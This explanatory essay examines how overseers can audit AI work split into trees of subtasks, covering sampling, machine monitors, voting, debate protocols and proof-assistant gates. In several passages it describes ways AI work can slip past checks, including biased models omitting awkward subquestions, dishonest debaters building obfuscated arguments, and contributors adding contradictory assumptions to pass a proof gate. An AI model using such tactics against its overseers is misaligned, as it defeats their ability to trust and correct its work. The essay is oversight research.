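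The overseer can also choose nodes by their influence on the root, meaning how much the final answer changes when the node's answer does. A system can measure this by changing one node's answer and rerunning the nodes above it, of which there are at most three. Doing this once for each of the 155 nodes below the root takes 430 reruns. At 500 tokens each, the reruns use 215,000 tokens and cost at most $2.15 at the prices assumed earlier. The overseer could then spend most of the reading time on the few nodes where a changed answer would reverse the recommendation.

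A test that changes one node at a time will miss faults that matter only in combination. It can also miss misconduct, which can occur in nodes that don't affect the answer. An overseer looking for misconduct should therefore sample nodes regardless of how much they affect the answer, and should widen the search after finding a case. Under the PCAOB's standard, discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader rethink than discovering an error.

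### Checking every node by machine

A machine can check all 156 nodes, which removes the sampling risk and leaves only the checker's own mistakes. Aksu's preprint calculates how good the checks have to be. The basic quantity is the odds that an answer is right, which are 99 to 1 for a node with a 1% error rate. When a checker approves an answer, the odds are multiplied by

(1 − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − recall).

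By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is sound by the chance of approving a sound answer divided by the chance of approving a faulty one. For a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, this factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5. If a checker rejects an answer, the system rewrites it until a version passes.

To keep the risk for the whole tree below δ, it is enough to bring each of the N nodes below δ/N, because the chance that something goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. For the transit tree and a 5% target, each node must get below 0.032%. Two independent checks are enough:

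| Checks per node | Error rate of approved nodes | Chance that all 156 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 21% |
| One | 0.11% | 85% |
| Two | 0.011% | 98% |

If each check reads the node plus 2,000 tokens of brief and instructions and writes a 500-token report, one pass over the tree costs about $1.56. Two passes wrongly reject about 10% of sound answers, which the system then has to rewrite too. These false rejections use tokens but no human time, unlike false alarms in an audit where a person investigates each flag.

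The method needs more checks and more attempts when the model or the checker is weaker. Aksu works through an example with a tree of 121 nodes, a model that is right 55% of the time, and a checker that approves 80% of sound answers and 20% of faulty ones. To keep the overall risk to 1%, every node has to pass seven independent checks. Because the seven checks together reject most sound answers, the model would need about nine attempts per node.

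Aksu's calculation rests on standard results, so the lack of peer review matters less than the assumption that the checks are independent. The preprint proves that checkers reading the same evidence can't together do better than the best possible decision from that evidence. Running one monitor twice may add very little. If the second pass misses exactly the faults the first missed, the chance for the transit tree stays at 85%. Different kinds of checks, such as a program that redoes the arithmetic and a model that compares each figure with its source, are more likely to be independent. Aksu (2026), a companion preprint in *Maestro Order*, tests the approach only in simulations, which can't show how independent real checkers are.

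Someone also has to measure the monitor's recall and false alarm rate. *Maestro Order* proposes estimating them from cases whose correct answers become known later, including through human spot-checks, and giving less weight to any checker that no longer distinguishes sound answers from faulty ones. Spot-checks measure recall slowly because faults are rare. At a 1% fault rate, a person who reads 3,000 random nodes, which takes about 79 hours, will find around 30 faults. If the monitor caught 27 of them, its recall is about 90%, plus or minus 11 percentage points.

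Sampling only the approved nodes still takes many hours of human checking. If 300 sampled nodes all turn out to be sound, probably fewer than 1% of approved nodes are faulty. But only 1% of all nodes were faulty before the monitor ran, so a useless monitor could produce the same result. Planting known faults would take much less human time, but as with METR's instructed misbehaviour, planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. The longer check is worth doing for a system that will produce thousands of trees, though the overseer has to repeat it when the model or the monitor changes.

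### Voting

A system can also lower its error rate by answering each question several times. Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for the general problem of using an agent that usually behaves well to build one of similar ability that fails much less often. He thought that splitting work among many agents required solving this problem too. If each of ten agents fails 1% of the time and any one of them can spoil the result, the group fails about 10% of the time.

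He proposed drawing three agents, letting them talk, and having each propose an action. The agents then vote by approving as many of the proposals as they like, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. Let ε be the chance that an agent is bad. Two or more of the three are bad with a probability of about 3ε², and those cases are lost. Exactly one is bad with a probability of about 3ε. If the bad agent's proposal wins a fraction w of the time in that case, the total failure rate is about

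3εw + 3ε².

When the two good agents can't recognise each other's proposals as good, the choice is random, w is 1/3, and the failure rate is no better than ε. All the improvement comes from the good agents recognising good proposals more often than chance. Applied to every node of the transit tree with ε at 1%, the scheme gives these results:

| How often a lone bad proposal wins | Error rate per node | Chance that all 156 are sound |
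|---|---|---|
| One time in three | 1% | 21% |
| One time in ten | 0.32% | 60% |
| Never | 0.03% | 95% |

Writing every node three times adds 156,000 tokens, or at most $1.56, before the discussion and the votes.

Christiano was mainly concerned with agents that turn against their users, but the arithmetic is the same for honest mistakes. He also explained that the problem is harder than running a computer program three times, because the program should give identical results each time, while three analysts asked for a comparable transit project may sensibly name three different ones. If copies with different good answers can't agree on one, a bad answer is as likely to be chosen as a good one. The scheme also assumes that the agents are about equally able, because a much cleverer bad agent could persuade the others. Discussion also takes time that the agents could spend on the question.

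Voting lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If each copy is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Even above 50%, voting can take many samples to become reliable. Aksu compares it with checking for a model that is right 55% of the time and a target error rate of 0.1%. Five independent checks of the kind in the 121-node example would be enough, or a few dozen calls including rewrites, while voting would take about 1,400 samples. The 1,400 comes from a cautious bound, and the number actually needed is nearer 950.

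Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are worth less than they appear. For example, three copies that all believe a bus lasts 30 years will vote for the same fleet. With a correlation of γ between voters, Aksu finds that n votes are as steady as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, the same formula as for sibling nodes. At a γ of 0.1, even a thousand votes are worth only about ten independent ones. If half of a 1% error rate comes from misconceptions that every copy shares, adding votes can't bring the rate below 0.5%. At that rate, the transit tree has a 46% chance of being fully sound.

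## What a checker can judge from one subtask alone

Sampling, voting and machine checks all rely on a person or a model being able to tell whether a subtask is faulty by looking at it alone. Wrong sums are easier to find this way than missing considerations. In the most detailed experiment with human judges, false claims got through most often because the judges overlooked gaps.

### What a local check has to cover

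Suppose one node in the transit tree asks which design costs less over 30 years. It receives five answers from below:

- Building the tram, including vehicles that last 30 years, costs $200 million.
- Tram maintenance costs $4 million a year.
- Building the busway costs $150 million.
- A fleet of 60 buses costs $60 million and lasts 15 years.
- Busway maintenance costs $3 million a year.

These figures come from the short tram and busway trace, so the node's answer should be that the tram, at $320 million, is cheaper than a busway with two fleets, at $360 million.

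A local checker takes the five answers as given because other checks cover the nodes that produced them. The checker starts by redoing this node's work. If the node had multiplied 4 by 30 and got 140, anyone with a calculator could find the error.

The checker also has to judge whether the composition step fits the question. If the node includes the cost of only one fleet, its recommended design is wrong even though every sum is right. A careful checker can catch this because both the 15 years and the 30 appear in the node. If the node below had contained only the $60 million cost of 60 buses, the checker would have to know or ask how long a bus lasts.

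A checker will find it harder to judge whether the node has the right subquestions. Suppose the water company must move the mains under the street before the tram can run, and will charge the city $70 million to do it, but no subquestion in the tree covers this. The tram then costs $390 million in total, $30 million more than the busway. All five answers are still true and every sum is right, so even a check of the whole tree would find no false statement.

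The composition step is technically at fault, because its inputs can all be true while its conclusion is false, but no line in the node is wrong. An engineer who has built a tramway would probably ask about the water mains within a minute, while a checker without that experience would find nothing in the node to prompt the question. A local check estimates the probability that an answer is right given only the node's text, but the overseer wants the probability given everything relevant.

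### Ought's film reviews

In its 2020 study, Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a small tree to support the claim. In the deepest version, called depth 2, subclaims supported the claim, and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

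The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. At depth 2, the trees contained 207 steps. Each judge saw a step without the rest of the tree and estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the evidence. At least four people judged each step, for a total of 1,552 judgements. The researchers scored each tree as a weakest-link task, so one step that the judges found unlikely was enough to reject the whole claim.

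To turn several judgements of a step into one, Ought took a percentile of them and compared it with a threshold. The choice of percentile and threshold mattered a great deal:

| Percentile of judgements used | Threshold | Precision (accepted claims that were true) | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 42% | 96% |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 50% | about two thirds |
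| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 25% | 84% |

Ought picked the settings in the first row after seeing the data, to get the best result with a precision above 0.80. If one more false claim had been accepted, precision would have been 0.83. An overseer who used these settings would catch 96% of false claims and reject 58% of true ones. That gives 0.40 on the score used earlier for monitors, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

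The 1st percentile is close to the lowest judgement, so one sceptical judge could be enough to reject a claim. This helped because most judges were too trusting. They disagreed widely about individual steps, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim.

Ought also couldn't show that a deeper tree worked better. When judges saw the main claim with quotations and no subclaims between them, precision was 0.82 and they accepted 36% of true claims. The difference from depth 2 is about one tree in each category, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read. Judges did better with either version than with the claim alone, where they performed at chance.

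At the settings in the table's second row, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence. One was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but none connected the two. In the review, the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not state that evidence was missing.

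Eight of the nine trees also had steps that Ought considered too complex, so judging a small piece of text wasn't always simple. In other cases, the quotations misled judges who couldn't see the rest of the review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" but meant immature adults, and the clues to their age were scattered through the review. Ought describes these as cases where a claim looks more than 60% likely given the quotation but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

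At the same settings, judges wrongly rejected 12 true claims. In half of these cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may convey that a film is good by describing its scenes over a long paragraph, and no short quotation would capture that impression. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

The results may be better than an overseer would get on ordinary work. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose and had been told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree.

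The method also took more effort than reading the reviews. Each tree needed about 32 judgements (1,552 ÷ 49), while a review of about 5,000 characters takes around three and a half minutes to read. Judges saw up to 400 characters of quotations for each subclaim and up to 600 characters of evidence for the main claim. With an average of 3.2 subclaims per tree and 7.5 judgements per step, the judges together read up to 14,000 characters per tree, nearly three times the length of the review. Using one judge per step would have cut this to less than 2,000 characters, but single judgements were too inconsistent to rely on. The method could take less effort than reading only if the texts were much longer and the tree didn't have to grow in proportion.

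### Noticing what is missing

Language models have the same difficulty. *When Verification Fails* (2026) tested them on claims in which the evidence supports the most prominent part but contradicts another. Models of different families and sizes did consistently worse on these than on claims with a single, simple fault, which suggests that they check the prominent part and stop. Ought's judges did much the same with the claim about China.

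A checker has even less to go on when material is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied models that review AI-written notes on patient visits. A panel re-examined candidate errors and upheld 32.2% of those about a wrong dose and 24.6% of those about invented content, but only 6.1% of those about omissions. The paper attributes this gap to judges having nothing to quote when a statement is missing, whereas they can quote a wrong one.

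*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at detecting text removed from a document, and did worse when less was missing. They improved substantially when placeholders marked the gaps. An auditor can't use that fix, because inserting the placeholders requires knowing where the gaps are.

A checklist is more practical. When the researchers on the clinical notes used an automated search to rewrite the judge's prompt, the search produced a prompt that lists the expected items and checks for each in turn. A transit overseer could similarly ask a person or a second model to list what a cost comparison needs before showing them the node's subquestions. The overseer would then look into any listed item that the node lacks. The list would catch the missing water mains only if it included utilities, which is another reason to start from the costs of a finished project.

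### How errors change the inputs above them

A checker who sees only one subtask assumes that the answers it builds on are right, and so can approve work that faithfully repeats a mistake in them. The best evidence of how much this matters on a large task comes from the book summariser that Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI.

A typical book was split into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each. The model summarized each passage, then condensed those summaries into about 20, then into a few, and finally into one for the whole book. Human labelers compared each summary only with the text the model had been given to summarize. For the final summary, that text was probably about three summaries from the level below, each at most 384 tokens long, which together came to around 1% of the book's length.

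A labeler needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary, but usually only 10 to 15 minutes to write a summary for a single node. Once training had reached the full tree, the researchers chose nodes for labeling by randomly picking a level, then a node within it. In a tree with four levels, this method selects the final summary as often as all 200 passages combined, so labelers spent a large share of their time on composition steps.

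To judge the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which comes to about 960 hours at 12 hours per reading. On average, even the best model's summaries were clearly worse than the human-written ones. Whole-book summaries also scored much lower than any of the individual summarising tasks, which labelers judged against each task's own input. An overseer who saw only the scores for individual tasks would therefore have overestimated the quality of the whole-book summaries.

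Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that accumulate from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance. The model had only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler who also had only the passage might well approve that summary. If the chapter summary then reported a proposal, it would match its input, and so would every higher-level summary that repeated the error.

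A summary can lose something important without an error at any node. Small signs of growing love or resentment can together be the main theme of a book, but each may be too minor for a chapter summary, so leaving it out would be correct at that node. Labelers reported that one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency.

Labelers also agreed less often about a summary when its inputs were incoherent, so checks near the top are less consistent. Recall measured on nodes with sound inputs may therefore overstate a checker's recall on nodes with faulty inputs, and those nodes most need checking.

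Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the original text when the inputs looked contradictory, but their models couldn't process enough text at once. An overseer of the transit tree could allow this by having checkers read the five nodes below each composition step. A checker would then read 3,000 tokens per composition step instead of 500, which takes about nine and a half minutes instead of one and a half. In a random sample of 59 nodes, about 12 would have nodes below them, so the total reading time would rise from an hour and a half to about three hours. Checkers would still see only one level down, so they could miss an error from further below.

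### What isolation keeps out

Isolation caused the mistake about the dance, but it can also keep improper influences out of a node. A model that answers "What does a bus cost?" in a separate context won't know which design the mayor prefers unless that preference is included in the question.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a model of the Claude 1.3 generation with 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The paper compared an ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered all the subquestions in a single text. In the other, it answered each subquestion in a separate context and then combined the results.

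| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was planted in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The second row measures whether the model uses its written steps. With a chain of thought, it usually gave the same answer despite the planted mistake, so an auditor who checked the steps would have learned little about where the answer came from. Writing subquestions alone made the model depend much more on its steps. But only separate contexts reduced the influence of the user's opinion, which the reasoning didn't mention in any of the samples the researchers looked at.

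The remaining loss of 9.2 points may come from the start and end of the process, where the model still sees the user's opinion. That opinion can bias which subquestions the model chooses or how it weighs the answers. In the transit case, a model biased toward pleasing the mayor could leave out an awkward question and answer the others honestly, and a local check is least likely to catch that omission.

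When the answer depends more on the steps, a faulty step also does more harm, since a planted mistake changed the answer a third of the time. The separation sometimes broke down when the model wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, then asked them again without fixing them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that they tested only one model on four sets of questions and had no direct access to the model's real reasons.

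This result is old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on current reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) both list decomposition as a way to make stated reasoning more faithful, but they present it as earlier work. Decomposition's advantage over a single trace may have shrunk since then. *Lie to Me* cites a later finding that reasoning models are considerably more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only hints about the user's opinion.

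*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often a single step was necessary for the answer in 16 recent models. A step was necessary less than 18% of the time in general-purpose models, but 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks in OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. If the aim is to make answers depend on the written steps, splitting the work may help less with a model like o4-mini. The study didn't compare separate contexts with a single one, so it doesn't show whether isolating subtasks still protects against the influence of a user's opinion.

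### Problems that resist splitting

A more basic objection to trees is that most difficult work doesn't divide into small, separate questions. If a tram can't get round a corner, the best solution may be to change the route, the vehicle or the timetable, but someone who knows only about vehicles will look only for a different vehicle. This is why people on design teams spend much of their time explaining their parts of the work to each other. Critics of factored cognition doubt that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could replace a team of ten. They add that companies haven't found a general method of splitting up such work, even though they would profit enormously from one.

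Some problems divide well, as assembly lines and competitive markets show. But if even one essential part of a problem can't be divided, a tree of subtasks can give a bad result.

In a relay experiment, each player worked on a programming problem for a few minutes and then passed written notes to the next. One participant, in the discussion of *solving math problems by relay*, compared this to returning to your own abandoned work without good notes and having to work out what you had done. By one second-hand account, players kept repeating each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. The experiment is limited evidence against trees, because relay players inherit half-finished work, while a node in a tree gets a complete question. The very short turns also made the test unusually hard.

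Defenders of decomposition reply that human organisations are a poor guide. Employees compete for money and credit, while copies of one model could share a goal. A company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, but a developer can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to any number of copies.

The critics accept the point about procedures more readily than the one about goals. In their experience, even small firms where everyone wants the same thing struggle to coordinate, because it is hard to know how a choice in one part of the work affects another. They also expect large trees to favour persuasive answers. When two answers conflict, the node above passes on the more convincing one, so after many levels the remaining answers may be very convincing but wrong, even if nobody is dishonest. Local checks offer limited protection, since what persuaded the node may also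 persuade its checker.

Part of this objection matters less for an overseer than for a developer, because the overseer only needs the solution written up in pieces that someone can check, however the system found it. A mathematician may see a whole proof at once and still write it out as separate lemmas. It is uncertain whether other kinds of argument can be written up this way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, describes the evidence on splitting claims into parts as mixed, because the split can add as much noise as it removes. The survey found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It also notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the claim states.

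The critics seem mostly right so far about questions like the transit one, where the answer depends on estimates and on knowing what to ask, but mathematics is different.

### Lemmas that a machine can check

Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof against a small set of trusted rules. *Choir* (Qi and Weber, 2026) describes a system that uses them to divide a large proof among contributors who may be strangers running unknown models. One model, the orchestrator, plans the project and publishes precise statements to prove. Contributors' models claim these as tasks and send back proofs.

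If a task is too hard, a contributor can split it by stating smaller lemmas, leaving a placeholder for each lemma's proof, and proving the original statement from the lemmas. The proof assistant can then confirm that the lemmas are sufficient before anyone has proved them. In the transit example, this corresponds to checking the composition step and whether the subquestions were enough. If the transit comparison had been a theorem that depended on the water mains, the proof would have failed without a lemma about them.

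Before a proof can enter the project, an automatic gate checks four things:

- The submission compiles from its source in a fresh copy of the project.
- It adds no new axioms, which are statements accepted without proof.
- It contains no placeholders, unless the contributor has declared it a decomposition.
- It hasn't changed the statement that the orchestrator published.

These checks take no human time, so there is no reason to sample. Errors also can't accumulate unnoticed, because the parent's proof counts as complete only when every lemma below it has its own proof.

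The gate can't check whether a proposed lemma is a sensible target. A contributor might reduce a hard theorem to lemmas that are false or just as hard, so the orchestrator reviews the lemmas after the gate has run. For Lean, a tool can confirm that the statement still means the same thing by checking all the definitions it depends on. For Isabelle and Rocq, the gate compares only the text, so a contributor could leave the wording intact and add contradictory assumptions elsewhere, from which anything can be proved. For now, the orchestrator and the human overseer have to catch that.

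Qi and Weber have tested Choir mainly on textbook-level mathematics in Lean with a few contributors. They also cite a much larger project at Anthropic, where a team of Claude agents completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks. That project used a related platform that also fixes each statement before anyone proves it. So a very large piece of reasoning can be split into parts and checked one part at a time, at least when a machine can check whether each part is valid.

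Parts of the transit tree could get similar treatment. *SoK* describes a tool called VeriFin that compares financial claims with companies' filings and passes the arithmetic to a logic solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. A similar program could check every sum in the tree. But a formal version of the cost comparison would also need a rule that the tram's total cost is construction plus maintenance. No proof assistant can derive that rule, so someone would have to add it as an axiom. Choir leaves decisions about new axioms to the human overseer, who would still have to notice that the rule leaves out the water mains.

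## Following a dispute down the tree instead of sampling

Random sampling rarely finds a single faulty node because the overseer doesn't know where to look. A model that has read the whole tree might know. In a guided descent, that model acts as a critic and leads the overseer to the fault:

1. The critic disputes the answer at the root.
2. It names the child whose answer it thinks is wrong. If it thinks all the children are right, it disputes the composition step instead.
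3. It repeats this at each child it names, until it disputes a composition step or reaches a bottom node.
4. The overseer judges that one node.

The method works because a wrong answer above the bottom level must come from a wrong input or a faulty composition step. So if the root answer is wrong, a path of wrong answers always leads from it down to a node whose own work is faulty.

Suppose the transit tree recommends the busway. The critic disputes the root and points to the construction answer, in which the busway costs $210 million. Under that answer, it disputes the $60 million cost of the buses, and then the claim in a bottom node that the city needs one fleet. It objects that a bus lasts 15 years but the comparison covers 30. The overseer can judge that objection without reading the other 152 nodes.

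The four nodes on the path take about six minutes to read. If the tree has one faulty node, four nodes drawn at random would include it 2.6% of the time. With three more levels of five-way splits, the tree has 19,531 nodes and the path has seven, which take about 11 minutes to read. A reader checking nodes at random would have to read 18,555 of them, which would take about 490 hours, to have a 95% chance of including the faulty one.

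False disputes take little time to check. If the critic objects to a sound tree, the path ends at a sound node and the answer stands. Even if the critic disputed all of 1,000 sound trees, following the paths would take about 105 hours, while reading the trees in full would take 4,100 hours.

A critic can also object that something is missing, such as a subquestion about moving the water mains. The second expert in Ought's experiment could not do this. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debates between people and handled omissions by adding a rule that debaters can also dispute, in every round, whether the stated answers support the conclusion.

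Another rule deals with vague wording. If a node gives costs "over the life of the vehicles", its author could later choose whichever meaning is convenient. So the critic may question a saved copy of the author, whose answers can't depend on where the dispute has gone since. To discourage idle disputes, a debater must also give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next.

### The theorem on human judgements

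Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 to train models through debates of this kind. In their mathematical version, the honest debater could need an exponential number of steps to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that avoid this. They call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the task takes, and the judge needs far less. The honest debater must also win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

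The setup has four parts:

- **The instructions, M.** Everyone knows them. They solve the task in T steps, some of which call for a human judgement.
- **Debater A.** It claims that following M leads to a particular answer.
- **Debater B.** It disputes the claim.
- **The verifier, V.** This is a simple procedure that can put questions to people.

A and B predict how people would answer from what they learned in training, so only V's questions take human time.

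If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is short. A writes out all T steps. B identifies one step as wrong and lists the earlier steps it depends on. V reads only these steps and checks the disputed one, asking a person if the check requires judgement.

If A's answer is wrong, at least one written step does not follow from the steps before it, and B can find that step by carrying out M itself. If A has followed M correctly, every step passes, whichever one B names. A and B each need time on the order of T log T, while V needs at most one human judgement, however many steps the task takes.

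People disagree, so the second protocol treats each judgement as a probability. At each step, A states the probability that a person would say yes, and A and B jointly draw a random number to decide the outcome according to that probability. B can stop the debate to challenge A's probability, in which case V asks many people and compares the share who say yes with A's figure. If B never stops the debate, V accepts the final result.

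Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on caffeine and learning. A has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and states a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in one study. If B objects, human raters look at that study, and A wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

This protocol requires a bound on how strongly the final answer depends on individual judgements. A task is K-Lipschitz if shifting the probability of every judgement by at most ε shifts the probability of the final answer by at most K × ε. The number of human judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on T, so if K stays constant as tasks get longer, the number of judgements does too.

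For a weakest-link task, K equals the number of judgements, so it grows as judgements are added. If 156 judgements must all be favourable, and the probability of each falls from 100% to 99.99%, the probability of a favourable result falls by about 1.55 percentage points, 155 times the drop for each judgement. This ratio approaches 156 for smaller shifts, so K is 156. The theorem saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, so it saves none here unless people's answers are practically certain.

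A constant number of human judgements can still be large. With K at 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million for a single disputed step, because V has to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point. Those constants were chosen for the proof, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer judgements. The result is still better evidence about how the number of judgements grows than about how many an audit would need.

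The theorems also assume that both debaters can predict human judgement accurately on any question, and that human judgement is a sound standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some kinds of questions. The argument must be short enough for the debaters to write out, though it can be longer than anyone would want to read.

The human judgements are mainly for training. When the finished system answers a real question, A and B still debate, but nobody judges the result. The user trusts A's answer unless B points out a flaw. An overseer who judged a disputed node at this stage would be doing more than the proposal requires.

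### Disputing a step in a trace

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the text a model writes while following instructions as a transcript, so we might hope to audit a trace the same way. They give two protocols for a long serial computation.

In the first, A writes out the complete state of the work at the midpoint, and B says whether the mistake comes before or after that point. They repeat this on the half B picks until a single step remains. A 60,000-token trace would need about 16 rounds if each token were a step.

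But each round requires a statement of everything that later steps may use. For the transit trace, that would be something like the ledger of current figures, perhaps 4,000 tokens long. Sixteen such statements total 64,000 tokens, more than the trace itself. A program could handle most of them, but the model would still have to write them all because an ordinary trace doesn't include them. Halving is therefore best for work that can continue from a short set of notes.

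In the second protocol, which is the one described earlier, B points directly to the faulty step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much this helps in a long computation. They count the bits that a judge has to read, and model the computation as a circuit of simple logical operations. Following a dispute down through the circuit takes at most one bit more than its depth. If one debater writes down the result of every operation and the other names a wrong one, the judge needs at most

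log₂(number of operations) + 3 bits.

For a million operations arranged 1,000 deep, the descent takes 1,001 bits and pointing takes 23. Of those 23 bits, 20 give the location and the other three are the disputed result and its two inputs. Letting the judge choose bits at random barely improves on this. The calculation assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers list as an open question whether real language models would show the same pattern.

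An overseer can benefit from a critic even when the trace isn't organized as a tree. In the short tram trace, the critic could quote step 3 and the sentence in the brief that sets the period at 30 years. If a dispute in the full trace involved 1,000 tokens of quotations, the overseer could read them in about three minutes.

However, the theorem doesn't cover ordinary traces. It requires each step to follow fixed instructions, so that the step is either right or wrong given the earlier ones, whereas a reasoning model guesses, explores and revises earlier steps. Under the protocol's rules, a critic could win by pointing to the error in step 2 of the tram trace, even though step 5 corrects it. The model could reply by citing step 5, and the critic could then cite any step between the two that used the wrong figure. A few exchanges like this might settle most disputes, but nobody has proved that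 they would.

A simpler approach would be to have the model write a separate argument for its answer once it has finished. One version of doubly-efficient debate does this by having A propose a solution and justify it step by step, and B dispute a step of the justification. The model's earlier reasoning can then take any form. This helps with checking whether the answer is correct, but not with checking the model's conduct, because a sound justification doesn't show what the model considered or did on the way.

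### Faults that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano identified the main objection to guided descent after running debates between people about physics problems. A debater defending a wrong answer could often build a large argument that had to contain an error, but neither side could tell which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. Someone who wants to argue that it has no prime factors can pick a number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. A quick test shows that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so an honest critic knows that at least one of the two claims is false. But a critic who could reliably identify the false claim, here and in each smaller range, could factor the number.

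Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would be a problem in practice, because the honest side could explain why factoring is so much harder than the test. They also give a more general construction in formal logic, where P ⇒ Q ("if P, then Q") is false only when P is true and Q is false.

Let F be a conclusion that both sides know to be false. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false, then claims both A and A ⇒ F. Together these claims imply F, and because F is false, exactly one of them is false. The debater then supports each claim with two others, using two more unsettled statements, B and C. The claim A rests on B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, while A ⇒ F rests on the two longer claims in the first rows of the table.

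| Truth of the unsettled statements | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A and C are true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A and B are false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

Each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, one of them false. Every composition step is valid, so checking those steps doesn't help the critic find the false claim. The critic can only guess which way to go at each level, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

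The overseer can't just believe a critic who says there must be a fault somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, nearly every step the overseer checks will be right.

Something similar could happen with the transit question. Suppose the tree's root estimate for the tram is $320 million, but the critic has learned from hundreds of finished projects that such a line never costs less than $400 million. Each estimate in the tree looks reasonable. The critic is right that the root estimate is too low but can't name the child that is wrong, and it may not be able to turn the pattern it learned into a short argument.

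In the physics debates, honest arguments were also long and fragile. One had about 30 nodes when less than half of it was written out. On the bottom claim the two sides disagreed about most, one side put the probability at roughly 100% and the other at 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. But according to the discussion beneath their post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

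They concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because it is small enough or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. If the debaters can write out the whole argument, a model could check every step.

This makes the objection less serious for a stored tree of 156 nodes. A critic can read every node, and it will find the fault if it can judge each one. The problem remains if a bottom node contains a claim the critic can't judge, or if the full argument is too large to write out. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation in the same way, by requiring A to write everything down.

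### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to handle arguments too large to write out. In their protocol, the side that built the argument has to find the critic's mistake, so the critic no longer needs to know where the argument is flawed.

The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a person judges the claim at the bottom of the tree. If the prover is right, it earns points in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise it loses points in the same proportion. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's. Each round also tests whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims are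 consistent with the one it gave earlier for the claim they support.

Suppose an argument rests on five subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each one an 80% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 80% is too low, it gains 0.2 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.8 when it is false. Its average gain is

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

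So the prover gains nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. The estimator can also say that exactly one subclaim is false, which is consistent with its judgment that the main claim is wrong.

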